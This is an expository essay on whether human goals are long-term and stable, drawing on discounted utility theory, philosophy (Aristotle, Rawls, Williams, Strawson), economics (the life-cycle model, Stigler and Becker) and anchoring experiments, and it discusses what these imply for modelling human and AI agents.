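# Are human goals long-term and stable or short-term? The evidence and what it means for modelling agents

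## What the question asks and how agents are usually modelled

A goal is something an agent wants to achieve, maintain or do, and that guides its choices. Theories in economics, psychology, philosophy and AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend) all rest on assumptions about how far ahead human goals reach and how long people keep them. A common assumption, especially in more mathematical work, is that each person has a single objective that never changes and a long future in which to pursue it. Whether this is accurate is partly a matter of evidence and partly a matter of how one interprets the question.

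Ana, a hypothetical parent in her thirties, spends an ordinary Tuesday answering messages, chasing a late delivery, cooking dinner and reading to her four-year-old. She also moves some money into an account for a house deposit. Nearly everything she does that day is for something due before bedtime. Over ten years, though, she buys the house and gets most of the way through raising her child, and days like that Tuesday contribute to both. The same facts might make her look short-sighted in an hourly log and like a planner in a biography.

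In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) places people at the far end of a rough scale of agency. A thermostat pursues a temperature, a chess engine plans many moves towards checkmate, and a human chooses goals, revises them and pursues them for months, years or decades. Levine leaves open what increases along this scale. This description of humans combines long pursuit of goals with revision of them, though either can happen without the other.

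### Horizon, stability, number and kind

The horizon of a goal is how far in the future the outcomes lie that the goal is about. One can also speak of an agent's horizon, meaning how far ahead lie the outcomes that the agent takes into account. Stability is how long the agent keeps the same goal, whatever that goal's horizon. All four combinations occur:

| | Stable: the person keeps it for years | Unstable: the person soon drops it |
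|---|---|---|
| **Long-term: about outcomes years away** | Raising a child to adulthood | A five-year plan to retrain, given up after a month |
| **Short-term: about outcomes minutes or days away** | A lifelong taste for good meals | An urge to check messages that passes by the next room |

A good meal satisfies within an hour, but a taste for good meals may last from childhood to old age. The retraining plan was the reverse, because it concerned a career years away but was abandoned by the end of February. So evidence about how far ahead people look is poor evidence about how long they keep their goals, and vice versa. People's values at thirty may closely match their values at fifty even if they rarely look past the coming weekend when they act. Likewise, someone who chooses impatiently in an experiment with money may still want the same things next year. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability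 Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes much the same distinction for AI agents. It lists planning and adaptation, which includes keeping a plan consistent over a long horizon, separately from goal persistence, which means staying committed to an objective despite distractions and competing influences.

People may also have one goal or many. In philosophy, monism is the claim that a single value, such as happiness, explains the worth of everything else, while pluralism is the claim that several things are good in themselves. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, give love, knowledge, piety and justice as examples of such things. A single mathematical formula can combine many goals if the person has some rate of exchange between them, but it is harder to apply when she has none. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences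 in AI Alignment*, describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equal.

A goal can also be final or instrumental. A person wants a final goal (also called a terminal goal) for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to bring about something else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that an instrumental goal derives its value from what it achieves. Ana's deposit is an instrumental goal, her child's welfare is presumably a final one, and the house may be a bit of both.

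This last distinction determines what counts as a change of goal. If rents collapse and Ana stops saving, she has dropped an instrumental goal, but what she wants for its own sake may not have changed. An agent with a fixed objective would have done the same on hearing the news. Counting how often people abandon plans therefore cannot settle whether their final goals last. Steady behaviour can also hide a change in the goal behind it. Because money is useful for almost anything, Ana might save for twenty years while her reason for saving changes from buying a house to retiring early to paying for her child's education.

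### The standard model

Economists and AI researchers usually start from a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that they can describe an agent's choices as seeking the highest expected number. When the consequences of a choice spread over time, the usual form is a discounted sum:

U = E[ u(x₀) + γ·u(x₁) + γ²·u(x₂) + … + γⁿ·u(xₙ) ]

Here x₀ is what happens in the present period, x₁ is what happens one period later, and so on up to the last period, n. The function u gives the utility of each outcome. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a benefit's weight for each period of delay. E is the expected value. Because the agent does not know what will follow from an action, it averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability. The agent calculates U for every available course of action and chooses the one with the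 highest U.

Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, write the same model with a discount rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ). A yearly factor of 0.95 corresponds to a rate of about 5.3%, and a factor of 0.5 to 100%.

Because the factor compounds, modest differences in it become enormous over the length of a mortgage:

| Delay | Weight left at γ = 0.95 a year | Weight left at γ = 0.5 a year |
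|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 50% |
| 5 years | 77% | 3% |
| 15 years | 46% | 0.003% |

Suppose that Ana can take a holiday worth 10 units of utility now, or save the money for a 90% chance of a benefit worth 30 units in fifteen years and a 10% chance of nothing. The expected benefit of saving is 27 units before discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, that is worth about 12.5 units today, so she saves. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth less than a thousandth of a unit, so she takes the holiday. Over an endless future, the present year receives 5% of the total weight with a factor of 0.95 and 50% with a factor of 0.5.

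In both versions of the example, Ana has the same u, valuing the holiday at 10 and the later benefit at 30, and only the discount factor differs. The formula therefore represents horizon and stability separately. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead she looks, and because u does not depend on the date, her standard for judging outcomes never changes. A person with a low γ and a constant u has stable, short-term goals. Modelling someone whose long-term goals keep changing requires a high γ and a different u for each date on which she makes a choice. A fixed-goal maximiser is any agent modelled as choosing every action to serve one unchanging utility function, whatever its discount factor.

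Economists have good mathematical reasons for using utility functions. Levine sets out the classic one, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences are not circular, that they do not flip abruptly when probabilities shift slightly, and that mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which it prefers. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function u, which is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point. But the theorem concerns one set of preferences. Someone could satisfy all four conditions on Monday and again on Tuesday with a different u each day. It is a further assumption that u stays the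 same over a lifetime, and the discounted sum is another.

Without such further assumptions the model would be close to empty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the case of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible utility function can account for this, but so can a degenerate one that assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. If any function is allowed, any behaviour maximises something. The restrictions are what make the model testable, and Frederick and colleagues list several besides a constant u:

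- The agent judges each new offer by how it would change her whole plan for the future. As they point out, people may have no well-formed plan, or may be unable to recompute it every time.
- What she enjoys in one period does not depend on what she had in another. Taken literally, Ana's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on where she ate yesterday.
- She discounts at the same rate for every period of delay and for every kind of good.

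If Ana's discount rate is constant across delays and she also applies the same rate at every date on which she makes a choice, her later preferences match her earlier ones, a property called time-consistency. If she moves from 5% this year to 10% next year, she may overturn her own plan even though each rate was constant across delays. People also reverse earlier choices because of present bias, the extra weight they put on what happens now. The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes the assumption behind expected utility theory in similar terms, saying that a person's motives stay consistent over time unless new information arrives. Under this assumption, Ana may change her mind often, but only when she has learned something new.

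Adding up a separate score for each period also works poorly for goals that stretch across time, such as the desire to keep a promise, an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Whether an act today keeps a promise depends on what one said last month, and a score for today's situation cannot reflect that unless the description of the situation includes the promise. A utility function defined over whole histories can handle the case, but it is much harder to infer from behaviour. Researchers can also treat an intention as a partial plan, an idea that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from the philosopher Michael Bratman.

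The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted sum in 1937 as part of a method for measuring utility, not as a discovery about people. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that he wanted a scale on which differences in size are meaningful. He used choices about spreading income over time as an experimental device, and assumed constant tastes to make it work. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that individuals actually maximise such a sum, and Frederick and colleagues add that he disowned any link between the formula and human welfare. Economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest. According to Frederick and colleagues, most economists would concede that tastes change, but they keep u constant for analytical convenience.

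Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on AI value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and judged that 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. The sample favours that result, because they gathered papers citing four well-known works on training AI systems, and most of those works use human feedback, a method with maximisation built in. They also judged that 53% of the papers treated values as static. That figure is less reliable, because annotators agreed on the question only 51% of the time and a paper could count as static merely because it did not explain how values change. One exception to the pattern is *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which gives each person a range of possible goals that may change, and whose robot forms no beliefs about which of them the person actually has.

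### Describing, advising and predicting

People use this model in three ways. Economists may use it to describe behaviour, for instance to forecast how much households will save. Financial advisers or government departments may use it to recommend a choice, as in cost-benefit analysis. AI researchers use it to predict how artificial agents will behave, often assuming that a sufficiently advanced system would have one fixed goal even though people do not.

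A model can describe someone's choices accurately without being good advice, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that Ana means to save, spends the deposit on a holiday and regrets it. A model with a high discount factor describes her badly, but it might still have been good advice. Suppose instead that she consistently applies a discount factor of 0.5 a year and never saves anything. A model with that factor fits her exactly, but few advisers would tell her to carry on. A model's failure to describe a choice can still count against it as advice when the person, on reflection, stands by the choice. Frederick and colleagues think that this happens often with choices over time. They argue that virtually every assumption of the discounted model has failed in at least some situations, and that people whose choices depart from it do not necessarily violate any standard they think they should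 uphold.

The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considers separately whether the first human-level AI will behave like a utility maximiser, whether far more capable systems will increasingly do so, whether utility functions are often a useful model of people's present preferences, and whether a person with enough time to reflect would arrive at values that some utility function captures. One commenter defends the model on the last ground, as a theory of what people could coherently value. Another replies that economists adopted it mainly because it made the mathematics easy. Both may be right, but we can't infer much from either about how Ana spends a given day. A finding about Ana would not automatically apply to a machine either, because engineers can write an objective into a system's training. Levine notes, however, that the trained system often does not adopt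 that objective.

There are three main views of human goals. The first is that people have lasting final goals, and most of the visible change in their lives is in the means they use to pursue them. The second is that people mostly pursue short-term aims, and the long-term direction their lives appear to have is largely the result of many short-sighted choices. The third is that people commit to plans and revise their goals, treating a decision as settled long enough to act on it and reconsidering it when they find reason to.

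## The view that people have lasting final goals

Someone who thinks that people have lasting final goals can accept that Ana spent most of Tuesday on errands, since errands can be means to something she has wanted for years. Philosophers have defended this view mostly by considering what it takes to have a reason to act. Economists have defended it by pointing to how much behaviour they can explain without assuming that people's tastes have changed.

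### The regress argument

The oldest argument comes from Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observes that people pursue many goals for the sake of further ones. Bridle-makers serve the art of riding, and riding serves military strategy, which aims at victory. He then argues roughly as follows:

1. The point of an instrumental goal lies in whatever it helps to bring about.
2. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, each goal would depend on the next one for its point, without end.
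3. Nothing would then give the series a point, and desire would be "empty and vain".
4. Desire is not empty, so people want at least one thing for its own sake.

Ana puts money into an account to save for a deposit on a house. She wants the house so that her child can grow up in one place and do well. If someone asks why she wants her child to do well, she will probably have no further answer, and she doesn't seem to need one.

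Aristotle ranks goals by how final they are. People want wealth and flutes only as means to other things. They want honour, pleasure and virtue for their own sake, but also in the hope of being happy. Nobody chooses happiness for the sake of anything else, so he concludes that it is the most final goal. He adds that happiness takes a complete life, since one good day does not make a person happy.

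The regress argument alone does not show that there is a single ultimate goal, because different chains of reasons could end in different goals. Aristotle allows for this. He introduces the single ultimate goal with an "if", which the 2024 Broadview edition of the *Nicomachean Ethics* keeps, and says that if there are several final goals, he is looking for the most final.

The final goal in a chain can be close at hand. Ana cooks dinner partly because she enjoys eating it, and she has reached that goal by eight o'clock. The final goal also doesn't have to last, because the argument is about what a person wants at one time. It would apply equally well to someone whose final goals were new each morning. Aristotle describes people who pursue "each successive object, as passion directs", and says that this is a matter of character as much as of age. A chain could also run in a circle, as when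 someone works to pay for a gym, goes to the gym to stay fit, and stays fit in order to work. Such a circle seems as pointless as an endless chain, but the argument needs an extra premise to rule it out.

If "happiness" just means whatever makes a life go well, saying that everyone has it as a single lasting goal tells us almost nothing about what anyone will do. Aristotle concedes that calling happiness the highest good sounds like a platitude. He then defines happiness as activity in accordance with virtue, which is more informative but is mainly a claim about how people should live.

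### Life plans and ground projects

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) adapts Josiah Royce's idea that a person is a human life lived according to a plan. The plan is a hierarchy, with a few general and fairly permanent aims at the top and more specific subplans below, which the person fills in when the time comes. For example, people know they will want to eat for the rest of their lives, but they choose a dish when they see the menu. Changes at the lower levels do not usually disturb the rest, so someone can revise her subplans constantly while keeping the same plan of life.

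For Rawls, a plan is rational if it satisfies certain principles of choice and if the person would choose it, among the plans that satisfy them, after careful reflection with full knowledge of the relevant facts. Suppose that Ana, at nineteen, can train as a nurse or as a dental technician. Several of his principles might help her:

- *Inclusiveness.* If nursing would give her everything she wants from the other job and something more, she should choose nursing.
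- *Greater likelihood.* If both jobs offer the same things, but nursing makes some of them more likely and none less likely, she should again choose nursing.
- *Postponement.* If she is unsure whether she will want to live abroad, she should, other things equal, choose a qualification that keeps the option open.

These principles often leave several plans standing, none better than the others, and Ana then has to judge for herself what she wants most.

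Rawls also rejects giving an aim less weight merely because it lies in the future. Ana may give less weight to an aim she is less likely to achieve, but the importance she assigns to each part of her life should not depend on when she considers it. Her discount factor in the discounted sum should therefore be 1. But Rawls does not think she should simply add up a separate utility for each period, because earlier and later activities affect one another and a life that gets better is generally preferable to one that gets worse.

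Rawls's account of rational plans is a weaker description of people than it first appears. The rational plan is the one a person would choose under ideal conditions, and Rawls allows that someone might live happily by spontaneous inclination alone. He counts even a decision to have no plan as a plan. He also assumes, without argument, that people can resist temptation and stick to a plan once they settle on it.

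A career also changes what a person wants. Rawls says that in choosing an occupation, people choose which desires they will have later. If Ana becomes a nurse, she will gain wants that she doesn't have at nineteen and perhaps lose others. By forty she could want very different things while still following the same plan. A defender of lasting goals can reply that only the plan's broad outline needs to last, but then it is hard to say how much would have to change before she had a new plan.

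The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) describes much of the British philosopher's work as an attempt to stop systematic moral theories from alienating people from their deepest values and life-projects. Williams's argument for lasting goals starts from the question of why anyone should want to go on living. Some desires matter only if we assume we will be alive. If Ana is alive next week, she would rather not have toothache, but avoiding toothache gives her no reason to stay alive. Her desire to see her child grow up does give her a reason, and Williams calls this kind of desire a categorical desire.

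In Williams's account, as discussed in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a ground project is a particularly deep categorical desire. It is closely bound up with a person's existence, gives her life meaning and propels her into the future. It may conflict radically with morality, but it need not be selfish and may even require self-sacrifice. If Williams is right, she can't simply trade such a project off against the other things she wants, because without it she might have little reason to want them.

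This may be the most persuasive version of the view, because it explains why some goals would resist change. In a passage on the quotation page *Bernard Williams*, Williams says that the concerns that propel a life may be "of a relatively everyday kind". They can also run out, as they do for Elina Makropulos, a fictional woman he discusses, whom an elixir keeps at the biological age of 42 and who is terminally bored after 300 years. On Williams's account, then, Ana has reason to have some categorical desire at every stage of her life, but its object could change from her child at thirty-five to a garden at seventy.

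### The life-cycle model

Economists reached a similar view by studying saving. Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg set out the life-cycle hypothesis of saving in two essays written between 1952 and 1954. Its basic idea, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, is that people save while they work so that they can spend in retirement. In *Life Cycle, Individual Thrift and the Wealth of Nations*, Modigliani (1985) says that he and Brumberg wanted to explain the known patterns of saving by assuming that people allocate their resources optimally over a lifetime.

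In this model, what people spend at any age depends on their lifetime resources (the present value of everything they will earn and inherit), not on that year's income. Modigliani treats it as self-evident that a typical person will want to spend at a fairly steady rate. The usual justification is that each extra dollar spent in a year adds less utility than the one before, so moving a dollar of spending from a rich year to a poor one raises total utility.

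In the simplest version, income is constant until retirement and zero afterwards, the interest rate is zero, and nobody leaves a bequest. Modigliani's illustration uses a span of fifty years, the last ten of them in retirement. If Ana earns $30,000 a year, the calculation is:

- Lifetime earnings: 40 × $30,000 = $1,200,000
- Spending each year: $1,200,000 ÷ 50 = $24,000
- Saving each year while she works: $30,000 − $24,000 = $6,000
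- Wealth at retirement: 40 × $6,000 = $240,000, which pays for ten years at $24,000

If she receives an unexpected bonus of $30,000 with forty years left to live, she spends $750 more each year. In a population of such people with equal numbers at every age, total wealth is yearly income multiplied by half the number of years in retirement, which here is five times yearly income. Modigliani recalls that this result was exciting because it was close to an early estimate for the United States.

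The model can also explain why people who want the same things behave differently. A large American survey in 1936 found that black families seemed to save more, or to run down their savings less, than white families with the same income. Modigliani attributed this to temporary income gains rather than greater thrift. He argued that black families had much lower incomes on average, so a black family at any given income was more likely to be having an unusually good year, and people save much of a temporary gain.

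He acknowledges that the model requires a good deal of rationality and self-control. Data on saving could help show whether real households have enough of either. But even a perfect fit would be little evidence about anyone's final goals, since Ana's reasons for saving can change while she goes on saving. The model holds her preference for steady spending constant and doesn't specify what she spends the money for.

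### Fixed tastes

The strongest claim about stability comes from the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977), who propose in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. When behaviour changes, they look for a change in incomes or prices, including shadow prices, which are not set in a market.

They suppose that people do not ultimately want the things they buy. People want things that they produce for themselves out of purchases, time and skill, such as the appreciation of music. Each of these has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the person to produce one more unit. For music appreciation, the price is

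π = w/MP − A

where w is the value of an hour of the listener's time and MP is how much appreciation an extra hour produces. A is the value of the time she will save later because listening now improves her ear. As her skill grows, MP rises, and appreciation will usually become cheaper.

Suppose Ana's time is worth $20 an hour and, for simplicity, A is zero. As a beginner, she gets one unit of appreciation from each hour of music, so a unit costs her $20, and she listens for 100 hours a year. Some years later, she gets two units from each hour, so a unit costs her $10. If she now wants 250 units a year, she listens for 125 hours. Stigler and Becker would say that she has the same tastes and faces a lower price, though a friend might say that she has grown fonder of music. If she wanted only 150 units at the new price, she would listen for 75 hours and still get more appreciation than she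 did as a beginner.

In their account, heroin has the opposite effect on skill, because past use reduces a person's capacity to produce euphoria and so makes each unit of euphoria more expensive. If the user's demand for euphoria responds little to price, he takes more heroin while getting less euphoria from it. They predict that a tax would affect addicts' use of harmful goods like heroin less than it would affect the use of goods that, like music, become more rewarding with practice. They explain older people's attachment to custom in a similar way. Older people have fewer years to benefit from learning new habits, so they may change less even if they want the same things as the young.

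Nobody directly observes a stock of musical skill or "euphoric capital", so an economist can assume whatever hidden stock would explain the behaviour. If that fails, the economist can redescribe what people are producing. Stigler and Becker, for example, say that followers of fashion are producing social distinction, or style, and they admit that this sounds somewhat circular. With enough freedom, an economist can fit fixed tastes to almost any behaviour, much as a contrived utility function can fit any shopper's purchases.

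Stigler and Becker accept that they cannot prove their thesis directly, and they call it trivial in one sense, because it only asks economists to apply ordinary economic logic as widely as possible. They defend it by arguing that the alternative is worse. Tastes can move in any direction, so an economist can explain any change in behaviour by new tastes and never be wrong. An explanation by prices can turn out to be false, because it must fit the rule that people demand less of something as it becomes more expensive. Suppose Ana stops going to concerts after her child is born. If evenings out have only become more expensive, a free babysitter should bring her back, but if her tastes have changed, it should make little difference.

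This is a good reason to assume fixed tastes when doing research, but a weaker reason to believe that tastes are fixed, since the babysitter might make no difference. Stigler and Becker also leave open why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, and would welcome an answer from another discipline. They hold constant only tastes for very general things, like distinction or euphoria, so most of the goals Ana could name might come and go without contradicting their view.

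They add that people with fixed tastes, applied consistently, would not value future consumption less just because it comes later. If someone's desire to consume in 1984 grows as 1984 approaches, that is a change of taste. Like Rawls, they arrive at a discount factor of 1, but they use it as an assumption about how people behave. They say they know of no significant behaviour that time preference has helped to explain. People who reverse their choices when a reward gets close are an obvious problem for that claim.

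### Convergence on reflection

AI researchers who want to build systems that serve human values benefit if those values are stable enough to aim at. They might rely on either of the two hypotheses about people in the forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?*. The first is that utility functions are often a useful model of people's present preferences. The post's author thinks the main argument for this hypothesis is that most of economics rests on it.

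The second is that a person's values would converge on reflection to some utility function V. It is named after coherent extrapolated volition, an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his original, stronger version, all humans would converge on about the same values. Under the weaker version, Ana and her neighbour could end up wanting quite different things.

One reason to expect convergence is that inconsistent preferences can leave people worse off. Suppose Ana prefers a flat near work to a house near her parents, the house near her parents to one near a good school, and the house near the school to the flat. She might pay a little for each swap and end up back where she started with less money. If she noticed this, she would have a reason to change her preferences. A commenter on the post adds that no AI system could fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so treating them as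 consistent may be a reasonable compromise.

But consistency does not determine V. Ana can remove the circle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each reversal gives a different ranking with a different home at the top. If the result depends on which home she happens to visit last, then reflection has made her consistent without revealing a goal she had all along. Rawls's ideal deliberation has the same problem, and he assumes for simplicity that it would select exactly one plan.

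Another commenter gives an example that supports the idea of deeper goals. At any given moment he is more likely to want chocolate than his children's company, because he is sometimes upset with his children but hardly ever tired of chocolate. He would still want an AI system to put his children first. So how steadily people feel a desire is a poor guide to how much it matters to them, although the commenter says he doesn't know how to turn this into a general rule.

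Nobody can test the convergence hypothesis directly, because nobody has unlimited time and information to reflect. Studies that follow people over decades can show whether their values last through ordinary life, but values that stay stable from thirty to sixty might still have changed if the person had reflected more.

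## The view that people mostly pursue short-term aims

On this view, what people want on an ordinary day is typical of what they want in general. Ana wants the delivery to arrive, the dinner to turn out well and her child to fall asleep, and even buying a house over ten years is mostly the result of wants like these. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a mild version of the view in an online discussion of future AI systems, which he expected to have mostly short-term goals and at least some long-term ones, as humans do. He made the remark in passing and gave no evidence about people. It is also hard to disagree with, because it leaves open how much the long-term goals matter. Ana may have forty aims that last only until bedtime and one that lasts twenty years, and she might give up any of the forty for the one.

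People who hold a stronger version usually rely on at least one of three claims:

- People often have no settled preferences to consult, and build them when someone asks them to choose.
- Some people do not experience their lives as extended stories.
- Even long projects run on rewards that arrive immediately.

Each of these could be true while the other two are false.

### Preferences built on the spot

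Decision researchers such as Paul Slovic use the term "constructed preferences" for the idea that people often work out what they prefer while deciding. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), tested how far this goes using a technique called anchoring. In an early demonstration of anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the actual number. People gave higher estimates after higher spins, although they could see that the wheel was random.

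Ariely and his colleagues applied the same method to prices. They showed 55 MBA students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and some Belgian chocolates, with an average shop price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. They then stated the most they would pay for it. A random device determined whether the student would actually buy a product, and which of the two answers would be used to decide.

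The fifth of the students with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. But nearly all the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. They seemed to know which product they liked more without knowing how much either was worth to them.

The students may just have been unsure what such things cost, so the next experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which people could sample before valuing it. The researchers played 132 people a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. They asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and asked the rest nothing. Over nine rounds, each person then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds.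 In each round a computer drew a random price. If the price was above the person's minimum, they heard the noise and were paid that price. Otherwise they did not hear the noise and were not paid. Overstating the minimum could not raise the payment, but it could lose the person a payment they would have accepted.

On average, people asked for 60 cents after the 50-cent question, 40 cents after the 10-cent question and 44 cents if they had heard no price. All three groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because people respond sensibly to differences in length or quality but start from an arbitrary level.

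They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose Ana would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine, and someone asks whether she would pay $25. Because $25 is within her range, she could answer either way. If she says yes, for whatever reason, she sets a precedent, and a finer bottle must now be worth more than $25 to her. Her later choices will be consistent with each other, and an economist who saw only those would conclude that she had well-defined tastes all along.

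One argument for fixed tastes, made by Stigler and Becker, relies on the rule that people buy less of a thing as its price rises. But Ariely and colleagues point out that Becker himself had noticed in 1962 that shoppers would obey this rule even if they chose at random from whatever they could afford. An orderly response to prices is therefore weak evidence of stable tastes.

The anchors kept their influence when the researchers changed the set-up:

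- *Higher stakes.* With noises ten times as long, and social security numbers as anchors, 90 students asked for $5.76 on average if their number was above the median and $3.55 if it was below.
- *A market.* When 53 students bid against one another in small groups, bids within each group drew closer together, but the groups with a high anchor did not approach the groups with a low one. For a minute of noise, the average bids were $2.11 and 67 cents.
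- *Several anchors.* When 44 students met three anchors in a row, the first affected their final price more than the latest did.
- *No money.* Another 59 people chose between drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and listening to the noise. After a question that mentioned one minute of noise, they would put up with 82 seconds of it on average to avoid the drink. After a question that mentioned three minutes, they would put up with 162 seconds.

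Other researchers have had mixed success repeating these results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, ran the product experiment in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, with similar goods and computer-generated random numbers. In one version, students stated the lowest price they would accept for each product, and in another, the highest price they would pay.

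| | Ariely and colleagues, buying (55 people) | Fudenberg and colleagues, selling (79 people) | Fudenberg and colleagues, buying (78 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average keyboard price, lowest fifth of anchors | $16 | $39 | $31 |
| Average keyboard price, highest fifth of anchors | $56 | $47 | $28 |
| Correlation between anchor and price, across six products | 0.32 to 0.52 | −0.11 to 0.21 | Close to zero |

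They also tried the procedure with simple lotteries and found no anchoring. They acknowledge that their changes to the procedure might explain the difference. Their participants were mostly undergraduates in a laboratory, whereas the original participants were MBA students in a classroom. If such differences explain the result, the original effect depends on details that should not matter much to a general theory of preferences.

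A separate dispute concerns the noise experiment. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated it and found a statistically insignificant effect about half as large as the original. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue in a blog post, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that this was not a failure to replicate. Nearly half of the prices in the new experiment were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to push them down, and the data were consistent with anything from no effect to a sizeable one. They add that the original results were too strong for selective reporting to be a likely explanation. They also report that the product result replicates in a class survey one of them runs every year and in another team's experiment with real purchases.

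These are good reasons not to dismiss the noise experiment, but they do not explain why buying prices for products in the laboratory showed almost no relation to the anchor. If the true correlation were as large as the original ones, a sample of 78 people would rarely produce correlations so close to zero. Arbitrary numbers probably do affect people's prices in some settings, but the threefold differences in the original classroom are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

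Even in the original experiments, the anchors affected prices more than judgements of what was good or bad. After hearing the longer noise, participants ranked it with ten other annoyances, such as a blood test or dropping an ice cream. On average they put it second, just behind missing a bus by a few seconds, and the ranking did not depend on their anchor. The anchors also did not reliably affect whether people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise. Participants knew roughly how much they disliked the noise compared with other nuisances, but had no firm idea of how much money would make up for hearing it.

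Ana might likewise be sure that she wants her child to do well without knowing what an evening with her child is worth to her in dollars. An economist who models her with a utility function needs to know how much of one thing she would trade for another, so constructed preferences are a problem for that model, but less of one for the claim that she has lasting final goals. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has called humans incoherent, but the people in these experiments were fairly coherent after their first choice.

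Ariely and colleagues also consider work, which is closer to a life goal. They suspect that employees have little idea what their time is worth in terms of consumption and leisure, and judge their pay mainly by what they earned before. If so, how many hours someone works over thirty years, and therefore how much they see of their family, may depend a good deal on their first salary. This is a conjecture, but it fits a survey of employers, who believed that workers minded pay cuts much more than falling behind workers at other firms.

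A constructed preference can also be long-term. Ana could decide on the spot to retrain as a nurse and still be nursing at sixty. If people do treat their first choices as precedents, an arbitrary choice might even lead to a stable goal. Most of the noise experiments lasted around 25 minutes, which is too short to show whether this happens.

### Lives without a story

Rawls described a person as a human life lived according to a plan. Many philosophers and psychologists accept the related claims that normal people experience their lives as a story, or at least as a collection of stories, and that they need to do so to live well. The philosopher Galen Strawson rejects both claims in *Against Narrativity*. Among those who accept such views, Alasdair MacIntyre thinks that a good life has the unity of a quest, and Charles Taylor holds that people cannot avoid understanding their lives in this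 form.

Strawson distinguishes thinking of oneself as a human being from thinking of oneself as an inner self, the subject having this experience now. A person is *Diachronic* if she naturally feels that this self was there in the more distant past and will be there in the more distant future. She is *Episodic* if she has little or no such feeling, even though she knows she is the same human being. Seeing one's life as a story requires something more than being Diachronic, such as a tendency to look for a pattern in it. Someone could feel that she has been the same self since childhood and still think of her life as one thing after another.

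Strawson describes himself as relatively Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and the water rushing towards him, but he does not feel that it happened to the self now remembering it. He says he has no sense of his life as a narrative and no interest in what he has made of it. He argues that a bad memory does not explain this, because the novelist John Updike had a powerful memory and still reported a persistent sensation that he was just beginning.

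Strawson's evidence comes from his own experience and his reading. He classes Montaigne, Virginia Woolf and Bob Dylan as Episodic, and Plato, Dostoevsky and Graham Greene as Diachronic, but he offers no measure that others could use to check these classifications. He suspects that the difference is largely genetic, and he regards being Diachronic as the norm. At most, then, he has shown that the universal claims have exceptions. In *‘Against Narrativity’ Reconsidered*, Hyvärinen agrees that many claims about the narrative character of the self are overstated, and says that he can identify with the Episodic person. Lukić (2024) replies that Strawson has limited the narrative view without offering a valid alternative.

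Strawson describes his practical concern for his own future as within the normal human range, though at the low end. He says he feels it directly, without any significant sense that his present self will be there to benefit. He does not say that Episodic people have only short-term goals, and an Episodic parent could presumably save for her child's education in the same spirit. His case suggests that how a person experiences herself over time need not determine how far ahead her goals reach.

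An Episodic life doesn't have to be unstable either. Strawson quotes the Earl of Shaftesbury, who said he would not mind becoming a new self every hour as long as he kept his "opinion", by which he meant something like his outlook and character. So far as Strawson cares about himself, he cares about how he is now. A person could care about that for seventy years, and it would be a stable goal with a very short horizon.

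He does create a problem for anyone who thinks people need a conception of their whole life to act well. He thinks the best lives hardly ever involve telling this kind of story about oneself, and that people can improve without one, as a musician improves through practice without remembering the practice sessions. He may be wrong about the best lives, but friendship at least does not seem to require a story. Montaigne, who complained of a terrible memory, thought he was better at friendship than at anything else.

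### Immediate rewards for distant goals

In December 2025 the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes proposed an account of how people manage to pursue distant goals. He wanted to explain two ways in which he expects advanced AI systems to differ from humans: humans are not single-minded planners, and they are usually comfortable with changing their goals.

Byrnes thinks the brain uses something like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a signal that scores what is happening to it. The reward function is the rule that produces this signal. He says that in people it makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and includes dozens of other drives.

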